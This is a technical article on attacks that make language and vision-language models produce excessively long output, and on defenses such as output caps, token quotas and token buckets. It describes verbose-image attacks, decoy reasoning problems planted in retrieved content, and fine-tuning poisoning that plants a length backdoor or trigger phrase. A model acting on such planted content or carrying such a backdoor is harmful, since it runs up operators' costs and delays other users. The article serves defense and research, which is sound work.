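# Defenses against attacks that make language and vision-language models produce excessively long output

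## How output-length attacks work and whom they cost

An output-inflation attack uses an input designed to make a language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, generate far more text than the request needs. The attacker usually aims to run up the operator's computing bill or slow the service for other users, so the attack is a form of denial of service. Conventional denial-of-service attacks flood a website with requests or send it oversized messages. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this case a single well-formed request of ordinary size triggers a disproportionate amount of computation, so it passes filters that count requests or measure their size. The closest equivalent in older software is an input crafted to make a hash table or text-matching rule run as slowly as possible.

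Legitimate requests, which are made to get an answer and not to impose costs, can also require long output. Examples include translating a contract or writing a complete software module. Such requests can overwhelm a service too. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), when the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its R1 reasoning model, heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computation needed for reasoning exhausted its capacity and disrupted the service. Operators can limit output, set account quotas, look for repetition, stop generation early or screen inputs, but any of these measures can also block or cut short legitimate requests.

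### Why a longer answer costs more

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, adding each to the input for the next step. At every step, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the server converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token. Decoding continues until the end token (end-of-sequence, or EOS) appears, as *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes. The server may also enforce an output cap, which limits the number of generated tokens regardless of what the model does. An attacker who keeps the end token improbable at every step therefore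 controls how many steps the server performs, up to that cap.

To avoid reprocessing the whole text at each step, the server keeps a KV cache for every running request: the "key" and "value" vectors that the model has already computed for each earlier token. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers in the model, H the number of key-value heads in each layer, D the length of each head's vectors, S the number of tokens held and b the bytes per number. The factor of 2 counts keys and values separately. For a model like Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (L = 80, H = 8, D = 128, b = 2), each token takes about 320 KiB. A request that holds 32K tokens takes about 10 GiB, and one that holds 128K takes 40 GiB, half the memory of an 80 GiB Nvidia H100 chip.

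Memory grows in proportion to length, but the work of reading that memory grows faster, because each decoding step reads the entire cache. For a prompt of P tokens and an output of T tokens, the number of cached positions read over the life of the request is

PT + T(T − 1)/2.

With a 100-token prompt, a 500-token answer takes about 175,000 such reads. A 16,000-token answer is 32 times as long but takes about 130 million reads, about 740 times as many.

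The bill rises less than 740-fold because each step also includes a fixed amount of work that does not depend on the text so far. At short lengths, this fixed work seems to make up most of the total. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that energy use and response time both rose roughly linearly with length for outputs of up to a few hundred tokens. Prices also reflect the difference between reading and writing. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

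### When the cost reaches other users

A server runs many requests on the same chips at once. In older systems, a batch finished only when its longest request did, so one inflated answer delayed the whole batch. Modern servers use continuous batching, in which the scheduler can remove finished requests and admit waiting ones after each decoding step. A very long request then occupies one slot while short requests pass through the others.

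Output-length attacks slow other users less than much of the literature assumes. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on vLLM, an open-source serving program, with a batch size of 16. Between half and three quarters of the requests were attacks that push output towards the cap. For ordinary users, time to first token (the delay between sending a request and the answer starting) rose by only 3 to 5.7 percent. Each later token took about 5 milliseconds longer, or roughly 7 percent, because at every step the chip reads the caches of all running requests through the same memory connection. Wang and colleagues conclude that the delay falls mostly on the attacker's own requests.

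That result holds while memory is plentiful. All running requests share one pool of cache memory, and the server cannot reclaim a block while a request still depends on it. Once the pool is full, a new request has to wait. If the server admits requests strictly in order of arrival, every request behind it waits too, even those that would fit. The server may instead evict a running request and rebuild its cache later, which uses computing time without producing new text. When Wang and colleagues forced a server into this condition, time to first token rose to between 75 and 742 times its normal value.

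The pool fills sooner when requests run longer. If an operator serves the 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips, the weights take about 130 GiB of the 640 GiB, leaving roughly 500 GiB for caches before any allowance for working memory. That is enough for about 1,600 requests of 1,000 tokens each, or about 50 of 32K tokens. Small increases in load matter when the server is close to its limit. Gu and colleagues studied small devices that pass difficult inputs to a shared cloud model. An attack that raised the load on the cloud 2.16 times made the slowest one percent of ordinary requests take between 2.26 and 12.8 times as long, depending on the pattern of arrivals. The attack did not work through output length, but extra load on a busy server delays other requests in the same way whatever its source.

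### How an image can do the same as a prompt

A vision-language model converts an image into vectors, and its language component processes these together with the text of the prompt. The pixels therefore influence the logits at every decoding step, including the logit of the end token. In 2024, Gao and colleagues exploited this with verbose images, which are photographs with hard-to-notice changes calculated to make the end token less likely and the text more varied. They asked four open models to describe these images, with output capped at 512 tokens. Average output length rose by a factor of 7.87 on photographs from MS-COCO and 8.56 on those from ImageNet. Replacing the calculated changes with random noise left the length almost unchanged.

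The averages hide a wide spread, as the MS-COCO results show:

| Model | Normal length (tokens) | Length under attack | Ratio | Extra energy per image (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 319 | 31.8 | 397 |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 25.7 | 306 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 2.2 | 164 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 7.1 | 1,784 |

These results required full access to the model's weights. Images made for one model worked unevenly on others. Those made for BLIP-2 led MiniGPT-4 to produce 297 tokens but BLIP to produce fewer than 15. Making one image took more than seven minutes of computation and about 67,000 joules, roughly 220 times the extra energy BLIP-2 used to process it once. An attacker who wants to waste more energy than it took to make the image must therefore submit it many times or get other people to submit it.

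All four models are small and old by present standards. Gu and colleagues review later attacks, including one that combines an altered image with an altered prompt to draw more than 10,000 tokens from a single query. Another needs only an ordinary customer's access but is much weaker, producing outputs at most about 2.3 times their normal length.

### What the output looks like

Operators see four forms of inflated output. In a repetition loop, the model repeats the same or nearly the same span until a limit stops it. Verbose images tend to produce long, varied text, much of it about objects that are not in the picture. Some attacks on vision-language models fill the output with tokens that the user's screen does not show, so the visible answer looks normal while the server keeps generating. A request in ordinary language may also set a task that needs a long answer.

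Zhang and colleagues instead classify the same material by whether the text still serves the task and whether generation is still heading toward a stop. They call excess output that meets both conditions "overthinking" and runaway output "unbounded drift". Drift often leaves signs that software can look for, such as repeated text, but overthinking may not. An attacker and a student can send identical requests for a 10,000-word report that differ only in purpose, which the server cannot observe.

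### Who sends the attack and who pays

The most direct attacker is a customer or free user who types the prompt or uploads the image. Where the provider bills by the token, the attacker pays for the extra output, at about 33 cents for 16,384 output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5. The provider then loses only if its price is below its cost or if the long requests crowd out other customers. On a free tier or a flat subscription, the provider pays for all of it. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model is in a worse position, because it pays by the token while its visitors pay nothing. The attacker needs no inside knowledge of the model. Gu and colleagues report that ThinkTrap, an attack that prolongs a model's reasoning through a public interface, consumes 50 to 100 times the tokens of a standard request. Every kind of defense can be used against a direct attacker, whether it acts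 on the input, the account that sent it or the output.

A third party can instead plant an image or a document for others to submit. The OverThink attack, which Gu and colleagues also describe, plants a decoy reasoning problem in public content that a model reads while answering someone else's question. The answers still fit the question, but the extra reasoning reached up to 46 times the normal amount. Another attack, which adds documents to the collection a system searches before answering, raised token use by up to 13.1 times without spoiling the answers. The attacker pays nothing per request, but the attack fails if the system never takes in the document or ranks it too low to retrieve. A user who pays by the token is charged for the extra tokens; otherwise, the operator pays for them.

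Account quotas work badly against planted content. They limit the total damage, but the excess output counts against the victim's quota, so the victim may lose access for the rest of the period, and the account's history doesn't identify the attacker. Screening can help only if it covers retrieved documents and uploaded images as well as the user's typed text. An output cap works the same way regardless of where the input came from.

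The remaining attacker corrupts the model through its training data and doesn't need to alter the input. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first tested how much output plain requests could produce. They gave seven models 125 instructions that asked for outputs of between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, such as repeating a word or counting upwards. The models refused or stopped early, and average output stayed below 2,000 tokens. The researchers traced this limit to fine-tuning, the later round of training on example answers, because a model seldom writes much more than the longest example it saw there.

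The P-DoS attack uses one poisoned fine-tuning example to raise the length a model's output can reach. OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten samples, so the researchers supplied nine ordinary ones and a tenth whose answer repeated a phrase up to the maximum length. The fine-tuning cost less than a dollar. Afterwards, GPT-4o answered requests for repetition with 16,384 tokens, the most the service allowed, while a version trained on ten clean samples averaged 489. On ordinary questions, the two versions scored the same and gave answers of about equal length, so a routine quality check would not have detected the attack. An attacker who publishes a whole model has more freedom and can train it to produce excessively long output whenever a request contains a chosen trigger phrase.

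Whoever runs the poisoned model pays for the extra output, whether they fine-tuned it on outside data or downloaded it already trained. Input screening is unlikely to catch the attack, because the fault is in the model and the trigger can be any harmless-looking phrase. Quotas can show only that an account is getting unusually long answers. A repetition detector would catch the looping output in the GPT-4o experiment. An output cap enforced outside the model also still works, as Gu and colleagues note for models whose weights an attacker has altered so that the end token almost never appears. Removing the fault may take further fine-tuning or retraining.

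### The amplification factor

Researchers usually state an attack's strength as an amplification factor, the output length under attack divided by the normal output length for the same kind of request. The result depends heavily on the denominator. Gu and colleagues recommend the median output length over a set of ordinary requests, chosen in advance, that match the attack in task, model and settings. They give the example of ReasoningBomb, an attack on reasoning models whose published ratio of 286.7 compares the output with the attacker's own short prompt. Against ordinary requests, the increase was six- to sevenfold.

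Let C be the output cap, N the normal length and r the share of the cap that the attack reaches. The amplification factor A is then

A = rC/N.

For an attack that runs to the limit, r is close to 1 and A is roughly C/N. Several published attacks on text models produce outputs above 90 percent of the cap. Neither C nor N is a property of the attack. In the GPT-4o experiment, the factor was 16,384/489, or about 34. With a cap of 2,000 tokens, the factor for the same poisoned model would have been about 4. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page lists a maximum output of 128K tokens. If normal answers were the same length as in the GPT-4o experiment, an attack that reached that maximum would have a factor of about 260, and each request would cost $3.20 at list price.

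The factor follows the cap even when an attack falls well short of it. Gao and colleagues repeated their verbose-image test on BLIP-2 with four different caps:

| Output cap (tokens) | Normal length | Length under attack | Share of cap reached | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.9 | 61.6 | 48% | 7.8 |
| 256 | 8.2 | 109.1 | 43% | 13.3 |
| 512 | 8.8 | 226.7 | 44% | 25.7 |
| 1,024 | 8.2 | 417.7 | 41% | 51.1 |

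Each doubling of the cap nearly doubled the factor, even though the average never reached half the cap. Normal captions stayed at about eight tokens at every cap, so the higher caps did not benefit ordinary users of this captioning model. Caps far above normal output length are common. Of 1,455 public translation models examined in a study cited by Gu and colleagues, 1,370 had a maximum output of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

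An attack with a lower factor can still use more energy. Verbose images lengthened BLIP's captions 32-fold and MiniGPT-4's only sevenfold, but they added more than four times as much energy per image on MiniGPT-4, the far larger model. The factor is also smaller when normal answers are long. If a service's users regularly need 8,000 tokens, the factor is only about 2 under a cap of 16,384, but each attack that reaches the cap still takes up as much memory as it would on a service with short answers. The operator can change the cap, C, in a configuration file, but the normal length, N, depends on what users need.

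## Setting a hard limit on output length

An output cap is the simplest defense against output-inflation attacks because it doesn't require deciding whether a request is hostile. Gu and colleagues point out that this gives caps an advantage over detectors. An attacker can keep adjusting an input until a detector misses it, but no adjustment makes the model exceed the cap. The cap also cuts off legitimate requests that need longer output, and the operator controls how many by choosing where to set it.

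### Limits set by the caller, the provider and the clock

The caller of a commercial model usually sets a maximum output length in each request, using max_tokens for Anthropic's models and max_output_tokens for OpenAI's. This limit protects the caller's budget but does little against an attacker who calls the model directly, since the attacker can set it as high as the provider permits. A company that runs a chatbot on another firm's model is the caller, so it should set the limit in its server code, where visitors can't change it.

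The provider's ceiling is the highest output limit a caller may request. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 128K tokens for all four of its latest models, including the smallest, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 128,000. Google's *Gemini models* lists 65,536 for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model. These ceilings have risen quickly. In 2024, Gao and colleagues cited 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8,192 for GPT-4 Turbo.

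An operator can set a lower cap of its own for each endpoint, meaning each address or function of the service that handles one kind of request. The model's context window, the most text it can hold with prompt and output together, is a further limit. Generation stops at whichever is lowest:

limit in force = min(caller's maximum, endpoint cap, provider's ceiling, context window − prompt length)

A time limit stops a request after a set period, however many tokens the server has produced, so it also covers delays that add no tokens, such as a slow external tool. Gu and colleagues note that it bounds waiting time directly, but that any request exceeding it returns a partial result or none. A time limit also allows less text when the server is busy. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, attacks on a server with memory to spare added about 5 milliseconds to each token, which implies a rise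 from about 71 to 76 milliseconds. A five-minute limit would then cut ordinary answers off at about 3,900 tokens instead of 4,200. If memory runs out and requests queue, a limit timed from arrival can expire before the answer begins. The operator can avoid this by timing from the first token and limiting queue time separately.

### What an output cap bounds

Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps from emission caps. An admission cap restricts what enters an expensive processing stage, so it bounds the work done in that stage. An emission cap restricts the results that leave the stage, so it may bound only the work done in later stages.

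The main example is object detection, in which software finds cars or people in camera images. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them to remove duplicates. One widely used program has a setting that limits how many boxes may remain afterwards. When researchers lowered it from 300 to 10, four different attacks left 6 to 8 boxes instead of 152 to 300. The program applies this limit only after making the computationally intensive comparisons, so the result doesn't show that the setting reduced that work.

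For text generation, a cap on output length also caps computation. Each token takes one decoding step, so a server that stops after C tokens performs at most C steps, but only if it enforces the limit inside the decoding loop. If a web application lets the model finish and then trims the displayed answer to 500 words, the server has already done all the computation.

An output cap doesn't limit prefill, because the server processes the whole prompt before it generates anything. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 input tokens, and a caller who asks for a very short reply can still make the server process all of them. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, a 900,000-token prompt costs $3.60, while a full 128,000-token answer costs $2.56. Operators therefore need a separate limit on input length. Input is easier to limit than output, since the server can count a prompt's tokens and reject the request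 before processing it.

The two limits together bound the memory a request can take, because the KV cache holds both prompt and output. Suppose the eight-chip server described earlier, which has about 500 GiB for caches, accepts prompts of up to 8,000 tokens. With an output cap of 4,096 tokens, about 135 requests fit even if all of them reach both limits, compared with about 40 at a cap of 32,768.

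A cap on each request also doesn't limit the total output of a task that takes many requests. Coding agents, for example, repeatedly call a tool, read the result and continue. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that max_tokens applies separately to each request in such a loop, so it doesn't limit the total cost. *TraceLab* (2026) found that coding agents took about eight steps on average to complete a response. At that average, a cap of 4,096 tokens per step allows 32,768 tokens per response, and an attacker can try to cause more steps. Operators can also limit the number of steps. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the loops that run Anthropic's own tools, such as web search, pause after 10 iterations by default, although the caller can resume them. Gu and colleagues conclude that separate limits don't limit the whole task unless something keeps a running total.

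### Measuring legitimate answers

To choose a cap, an operator needs to know how long legitimate answers are. For each answer, the server should record the number of tokens, the task, the customer tier, the model, and whether the answer ended on its own or was cut off at a limit.

Each task needs its own measurement because typical lengths differ so much. BLIP-2's normal captions ran to about 8 tokens in tests by Gao and colleagues. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* analyzed, the median step produced 252 tokens with Claude and 184 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nine steps in ten stayed under about 1,700 tokens, and the 99th percentile was a few thousand. Steps are short partly because many contain only the details of a tool call. For example, Codex often produces only about 40 tokens to wait for a command to finish or to interrupt it. A chatbot asked for a complete program in one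 answer will need far more, so a cap based on agent steps would be too low for it.

*ServeGen* (2025), an analysis of production traffic, found that output lengths fit an exponential distribution. If the mean is m, the share of answers longer than L tokens is then

e^(−L/m).

Such a distribution is memoryless, so an answer that has already reached 2,000 tokens has on average another m tokens to go, the same as an answer that has just started. The server therefore can't use the length so far to predict how soon a legitimate answer will end. The operator can also use the formula to estimate the cap. A cap of m ln(1/q) tokens cuts off a share q of legitimate answers, and the amplification factor at that cap is ln(1/q). The factor is about 4.6 if the operator accepts cutting off 1 percent of answers, 5.3 for 0.5 percent and 6.9 for 0.1 percent.

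That estimate will be too low if very long answers are more common than the exponential distribution predicts. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) treats output length as heavy-tailed even for a single prompt, so repeating a prompt occasionally produces an answer far longer than the rest. A cap can therefore cut off an answer to a prompt whose earlier answers fit within it. A test that runs each prompt only once will also miss some of the longest answers. Reading the percentile from recorded traffic is safer than calculating it from the mean.

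Recorded traffic can also mislead. If the service already has a cap, the longest answers were cut off there, and the records don't show how long they would have been. The operator can raise the cap for a sample of trusted accounts and measure their answers. Attacks in the records cause a more serious error. If 1 percent of the measured requests were attacks that ran to the old cap, the 99.5th percentile will equal that cap, and setting the new limit there will change nothing. The sample also has to be large. Among 100,000 answers, 500 lie above the 99.5th percentile, but among 1,000 only about five do, too few to locate it reliably.

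A service without traffic of its own can start from published data. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a one-year production trace covering both popular and rarely used models. They argue that earlier studies often covered periods too short to show how use changes.

### Choosing the number

Suppose a service answers 100,000 legitimate requests a day with a mean length of 400 tokens, and 4,096 tokens is the 99.5th percentile. A cap of 4,096 cuts off 500 of those answers. An attack that runs to the cap uses about 10 times as many output tokens as a normal request. If the cap is 32,768, it uses about 82 times as many. The table adds the provider ceiling of 128,000 and shows what 1,000 such attacks a day would do to the service, at Claude Opus 5.5's list price:

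| Output cap (tokens) | Multiple of mean length | Output price per attack | Output added by 1,000 attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10 | $0.08 | 10% |
| 32,768 | 82 | $0.66 | 82% |
| 128,000 | 320 | $2.56 | 320% |

Cached reads rise even faster. With a 100-token prompt, a 4,096-token answer takes about 73 times as many cached reads as a 400-token answer, and a 32,768-token answer takes about 4,500 times as many.

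This service also shows why the mean is not enough to set a cap. If answer lengths followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 400 tokens, the 99.5th percentile would be about 2,100 tokens, and only about four answers in 100,000 would exceed 4,096. An operator who relied on that formula would expect the cap to cut off about four answers a day, but it would cut off 500.

Raising the cap to 32,768 would keep at most those 500 answers from being cut off. Even if each used the whole allowance, their output would cost about $330 a day. An attacker could impose the same cost with 500 requests, and the higher cap would not stop them from sending more. The reason for a low default cap is therefore what attackers could do with the extra allowance, since legitimate long answers cost little in total when they are rare.

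A cap based on a percentile of all requests can still badly affect a small group of users. If the 500 cut answers are spread across many users who each lose one in 200, most will put up with it. But if they all come from a few translators who work with long contracts, the cap makes the service useless to them. Gu and colleagues raise the same concern about fairness, since token caps most affect difficult but valid requests. Before adopting a cap, the operator should check the share of answers it would cut for each task and each large customer.

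A low cap makes sense for free users, while customers who pay by the token can have a higher one on the same endpoint if the server has enough memory. Some functions don't allow the cap to be set too low. For example, OpenAI rejects any cap below 20,000 tokens for requests that trigger compaction, in which a model condenses a long conversation.

Few developers of translation models appear to have chosen their limits this way. The nearly uniform limits of 500 to 600 tokens on the public models mentioned above suggest that many developers kept a default. A translation service could do better by calculating a cap for each request, because the source text largely determines the length of the translation. For example, a cap of three times the source length plus 20 tokens would allow 80 tokens for a 20-token sentence. This rule would not suit a general chatbot, because input length was only weakly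 related to output length across the production traffic in *ServeGen*.

Direct tests of percentile caps against attacks are scarce. Gu and colleagues found one in video tracking, where a defense called TrackShield caps the number of objects entering each matching step at the 99th percentile of normal traffic. Under attack, these caps alone reduced tracking time from 139.90 to 12.62 milliseconds per frame. In another tracker, a slow step ran before the caps and still took up 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds that tracking required under attack. An output cap similarly doesn't limit prefill, which runs before the model generates any output. Gu and colleagues found no comparable measurement for servers that run language models.

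### Tasks that need long output

Anthropic estimates that 1 million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words for its recent models, so a cap of 4,096 tokens allows about 2,300 words, a cap of 32,768 allows about 18,000, and a cap of 128,000 allows about 71,000. Transcribing a 30-page scanned document with 400 words per page takes about 21,600 tokens, so a cap of 4,096 would stop the model on the sixth page. The same cap would also cut off long reports and complete software modules.

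In an appendix to their paper on verbose images, Gao and colleagues argue that limiting length is infeasible because needs vary so much. In one example, a request to describe a picture in one sentence produced 10 tokens, while a request for a detailed description produced 223. They argue that providers therefore choose large limits, and that verbose images can raise costs without exceeding them. They add that providers keep raising the maximum to improve the service, which gives the attack more room. The later rise in limits to 128K supports this last point.

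Their own measurements weaken the broader claim. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, a verbose image made BLIP-2 use 586 joules on average. With a cap of 128, it used 91 joules, or 85 percent less. A normal image used about 13 joules, so the lower cap removed most of the attack's effect but not all of it. Normal captions fit easily within 128 tokens. The variety of needs is a good argument against a single cap for every task, but a weaker one where an operator can set a different cap for each task, such as 128 tokens for one-sentence captions and 512 for detailed descriptions.

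It is harder to set a limit that accommodates difficult reasoning problems. Reasoning models generate extra tokens to work through a problem before they answer, and the caller usually can't see them in full. According to OpenAI's guide to these models, one problem may take a few hundred reasoning tokens and another tens of thousands. OpenAI counts these tokens towards max_output_tokens and charges for them as output. Anthropic also counts thinking and visible text together. Counting both is the right rule for defense, because ThinkTrap and OverThink inflate the reasoning, which a cap on visible text alone would not limit.

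Because reasoning tokens count toward the limit, a cap based only on the length of visible answers will be too low. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting with reasoning models. If a normal answer takes 400 tokens, including reasoning, a cap of 25,000 lets an attack generate more than 60 times as many. The operator can't choose the right cap from the length of the prompt, since a short question may need a long proof. Gu and colleagues therefore prefer budgets that adapt to the difficulty of the problem, though an attacker can try to make a problem look difficult. Asking the model to be brief or lowering its effort setting reduces average length but doesn't enforce a maximum.

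### What happens at the cap

When an answer reaches the cap, the server has to indicate to the caller that the text is incomplete. Anthropic's API returns the stop reason "max_tokens" instead of "end_turn", which marks a natural ending. If the context window filled up first, the stop reason is "model_context_window_exceeded". OpenAI's API sets the response's status to "incomplete" and lists the token limit as the reason.

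Software can easily miss these signals. Anthropic returns a truncated answer as a successful response, so a program that checks only for errors will treat it as complete. A reader may notice a story that stops mid-sentence, but a list of contract terms cut off after a full line can look finished. Gu and colleagues observe that a cap replaces delay with missing or incorrect results, which the operator should count as a drawback of the defense. At the least, the application should add a notice that the text was cut off, as Anthropic recommends.

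A cap can also leave the user without an answer. OpenAI warns that a reasoning model may reach the limit before it writes any visible text, in which case the caller still pays for the input and the reasoning. Truncation is equally damaging in the middle of a tool call, because a program can't run an incomplete command. Anthropic advises repeating such a request with a higher maximum, which makes the server redo the work it did before reaching the old limit.

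One remedy for truncation is for the application to send the partial answer back and ask the model to continue. Anthropic's sample code does this with a maximum of 4,096 tokens per request and stops after three requests, for a maximum total of 12,288 tokens. If output lengths were exponential with a mean of 400 tokens, almost every truncated answer would finish in the second request. With a heavier tail, some would need several more requests.

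Resuming a capped answer costs extra because each new request has to process the text written so far. Producing a 32,768-token answer in eight pieces of 4,096 means processing 114,688 tokens of earlier output. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, that adds about $0.46 to an output cost of $0.66, before any discount for text the server still holds in a cache. Text can also be repeated or lost where the pieces join. In return, the server frees memory between pieces and can check the account's remaining allowance before starting the next one. This protection depends on limiting the number of continuations, because an application that continues automatically until the model stops has effectively removed the cap.

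Another remedy is to keep the default cap low and let callers who expect a long answer opt in to a higher one. This works well against planted images and documents, because the people who submit them usually haven't asked for long output. For the same reason, it limits the damage from a poisoned model that produces 16,000 tokens in response to a short question. A direct attacker can opt in too, so access to the higher cap has to depend on payment, an established account or a token quota.

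An operator can limit who is harmed by attacks that request long output by sending short and long requests to separate queues, each with its own machines and cap. Gu and colleagues describe a system that estimates how many tokens a request will need and routes it to a group of machines of suitable size. This avoids preparing every machine for the longest possible request, which can reduce the number of requests the hardware handles at once by a factor of four to eight. An attack in the short queue stops at the low cap, while one in the long queue delays only other long requests, so most of the harm falls on legitimate users who need long output. Anthropic already separates some requests this way. Its 128K ceiling applies to requests answered immediately, and several models have a separate limit for batch requests, which customers submit in bulk for later processing. A batch queue suits a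 long translation that can wait an hour, but not a conversation.

### Monitoring the cap

After setting a cap, the operator should track the share of answers that reach it, separately for each endpoint, tier and model. If the cap is at the 99.5th percentile of answer length, 500 of every 100,000 answers are expected to reach it. If requests are independent, random variation will usually move that count by no more than about 45. A rise to 1,000 is therefore a real change, but the cause could be an attack, new users with longer tasks or a new version of the model.

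Mean length alone is a poor warning signal. Gao and colleagues found that verbose images tend to produce either long or short outputs. The short ones occur when the attack fails or the model replies that it can't describe the picture. A small number of successful attacks may therefore barely move the mean but double the number of answers that reach the cap. The operator can then check which accounts received those answers. If there are only a few, a direct attack or a few heavy users is likely. If many unrelated accounts reach the cap after submitting the same image or document, the content probably carries the attack. A low count doesn't rule out attacks, since an attacker may deliberately keep outputs just below the cap.

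Normal daily changes can also be large. In one workload that *ServeGen* examined, average output length fell by 18 percent between midnight and the afternoon. If lengths were exponentially distributed and the cap cut off 0.5 percent of answers at midnight, the same cap would cut off only about 0.16 percent in the afternoon. Comparing each hour with the same hour on earlier days avoids mistaking this cycle for an attack.

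The operator should measure again whenever the model changes. Anthropic's newer models split text into smaller tokens, so a 4,096-token cap that used to allow about 3,100 words now allows about 2,300. A new model may also reason where the old one did not. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a request that ran without reasoning on Claude Sonnet 4.6 produces reasoning tokens on Claude Sonnet 5 if sent unchanged. Those tokens count towards max_tokens, so AWS tells customers to revisit that setting.

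## Limiting what each account can consume

An output cap limits a single request, but an account can send many. Services usually also limit how many requests each account may send per minute. This works well when all requests use about the same amount of compute, but language-model requests do not. If the mean answer is 400 tokens, an account that sends 10 requests a minute normally produces about 4,000 output tokens a minute. If every answer runs to a cap of 32,768 tokens, the same 10 requests produce about 328,000.

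Memory use rises even more, because longer requests overlap more. Suppose the server generates 14 tokens a second for each running request. A 400-token answer takes about 29 seconds, so at 10 requests a minute about five run at once. A 32,768-token answer takes 39 minutes, so about 390 would run at once. With 100-token prompts, the KV caches of those 390 requests would hold about 6.4 million tokens. The eight-chip server described earlier has room for about 1.6 million, so this one account would fill its memory in about 20 minutes.

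The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software risks, calls this kind of problem "unbounded consumption". The 2026 edition of its list ranks it sixth among the ten most critical risks for applications built on language models, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The safeguards OWASP recommended in an earlier edition, as summarized by SC Media, include restricting query size and complexity, controlling request volume with rate limits and quotas, and monitoring resource use. To defend against output-inflation attacks, the quota has to count tokens as well as requests.

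### Token quotas and token buckets

A token quota limits how many tokens one account may use in a period. The simplest kind resets at fixed times, such as the start of each minute. An account can then use one full allowance just before the reset and another just after it, so the server gets two minutes' worth of work within seconds.

A token bucket avoids this by refilling continuously. The method comes from computer networking, where a "token" is a permit to send data. Here each permit covers one token of text. An account's bucket starts full with B tokens and refills at R tokens a second, but never above B. The server subtracts what each request uses and refuses new requests when the balance is too low. If the balance never falls below zero, the most an account can use in W seconds is

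B + RW.

With B = 10,000 and R = 100, an account in continuous use can consume 16,000 tokens in its first minute and 6,000 in each minute after that.

The server doesn't know how long an answer will be when the request arrives, so the operator has to decide when to charge for it. One method reserves the maximum possible output at the start and returns the unused part at the end. The other charges for output as the model generates it. Suppose an account with 10,000 tokens sends three requests at once, each with a maximum output of 4,096 tokens, and each answer turns out to be 400 tokens long. Leaving out the prompts and the refill, the balance changes as follows:

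| Event | Balance if the server reserves the maximum | Balance if it charges as it generates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| First request arrives | 5,904 | 10,000 |
| Second request arrives | 1,808 | 10,000 |
| Third request arrives | 1,808 (request refused) | 10,000 |
| All admitted requests finish | 9,200 | 8,800 |

Reservation refuses the third request even though all three together need only 1,200 tokens. Charging for tokens as they are generated admits all three, but it would also admit an attacker's 20 simultaneous requests, because none of them has used anything yet. If all 20 run to the cap, they produce 81,920 tokens, about eight times the balance. The server must either stop the answers midway or let the balance go negative and refuse new requests until the refill brings it back to zero, which takes about 12 minutes at 100 tokens a second. Limiting each account to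 four running requests would reduce their maximum combined output to 16,384 tokens.

Reservation also requires a bucket at least as large as the largest request the service accepts. The 30-page transcription discussed earlier needs about 21,600 tokens, so it could not start with a bucket of 10,000, however long the user waited.

### How providers charge for output

Anthropic uses a token bucket and counts output tokens against the limit as the model generates them. *Rate limits* lists separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. For Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests and 400,000 output tokens a minute. If 4,000 requests each produced 128,000 tokens, the total would exceed 500 million, so the request limit alone would do little against output inflation. The output limit allows only about three 128,000-token answers a minute.

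Anthropic also applies a ramp limit, which restricts how quickly an account's usage can grow. An account can exceed its highest recent per-minute usage only by a fixed amount, though the limit never falls below a starting level. This slows an attack launched from an account with little recent usage. It can also block a legitimate bulk job, so Anthropic advises customers to start such jobs at a low rate and increase it gradually.

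Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts models from several companies, reserves quota for the longest output a request allows. In an example from AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, a request has 4,000 input tokens that count toward the quota and a maximum output of 32,000, so Bedrock deducts 36,000 tokens at the start. The answer is 1,000 tokens long, and each output token counts five times for this model, so the final deduction is 9,000 and Bedrock returns 27,000 to the account's quota. For Claude Opus 5.5, each output token counts ten times.

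In this example, the initial reservation counts each possible output token only once, so the final charge can exceed it. If the answer had used all 32,000 output tokens, the final charge would have been 164,000, more than four times the reservation. AWS adjusts the charge periodically while the model generates, but an attacker may be able to start several long requests before the adjustments catch up. An operator who copies this design can avoid the gap by giving output tokens the same weight in the reservation as in the final charge.

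Reserving quota for the maximum output gives callers a reason to set a realistic maximum. According to AWS re:Post, Bedrock assumes 64,000 tokens if a caller leaves max_tokens unset for Claude Sonnet, so a 1,000-token prompt with a 100-token answer temporarily reserves 65,000 tokens of quota. Databricks also reserves the caller's maximum and returns what the answer doesn't use. Anthropic doesn't count max_tokens toward its rate limits, so its customers gain no quota by lowering it, but a low maximum still protects them against content planted to trigger long output.

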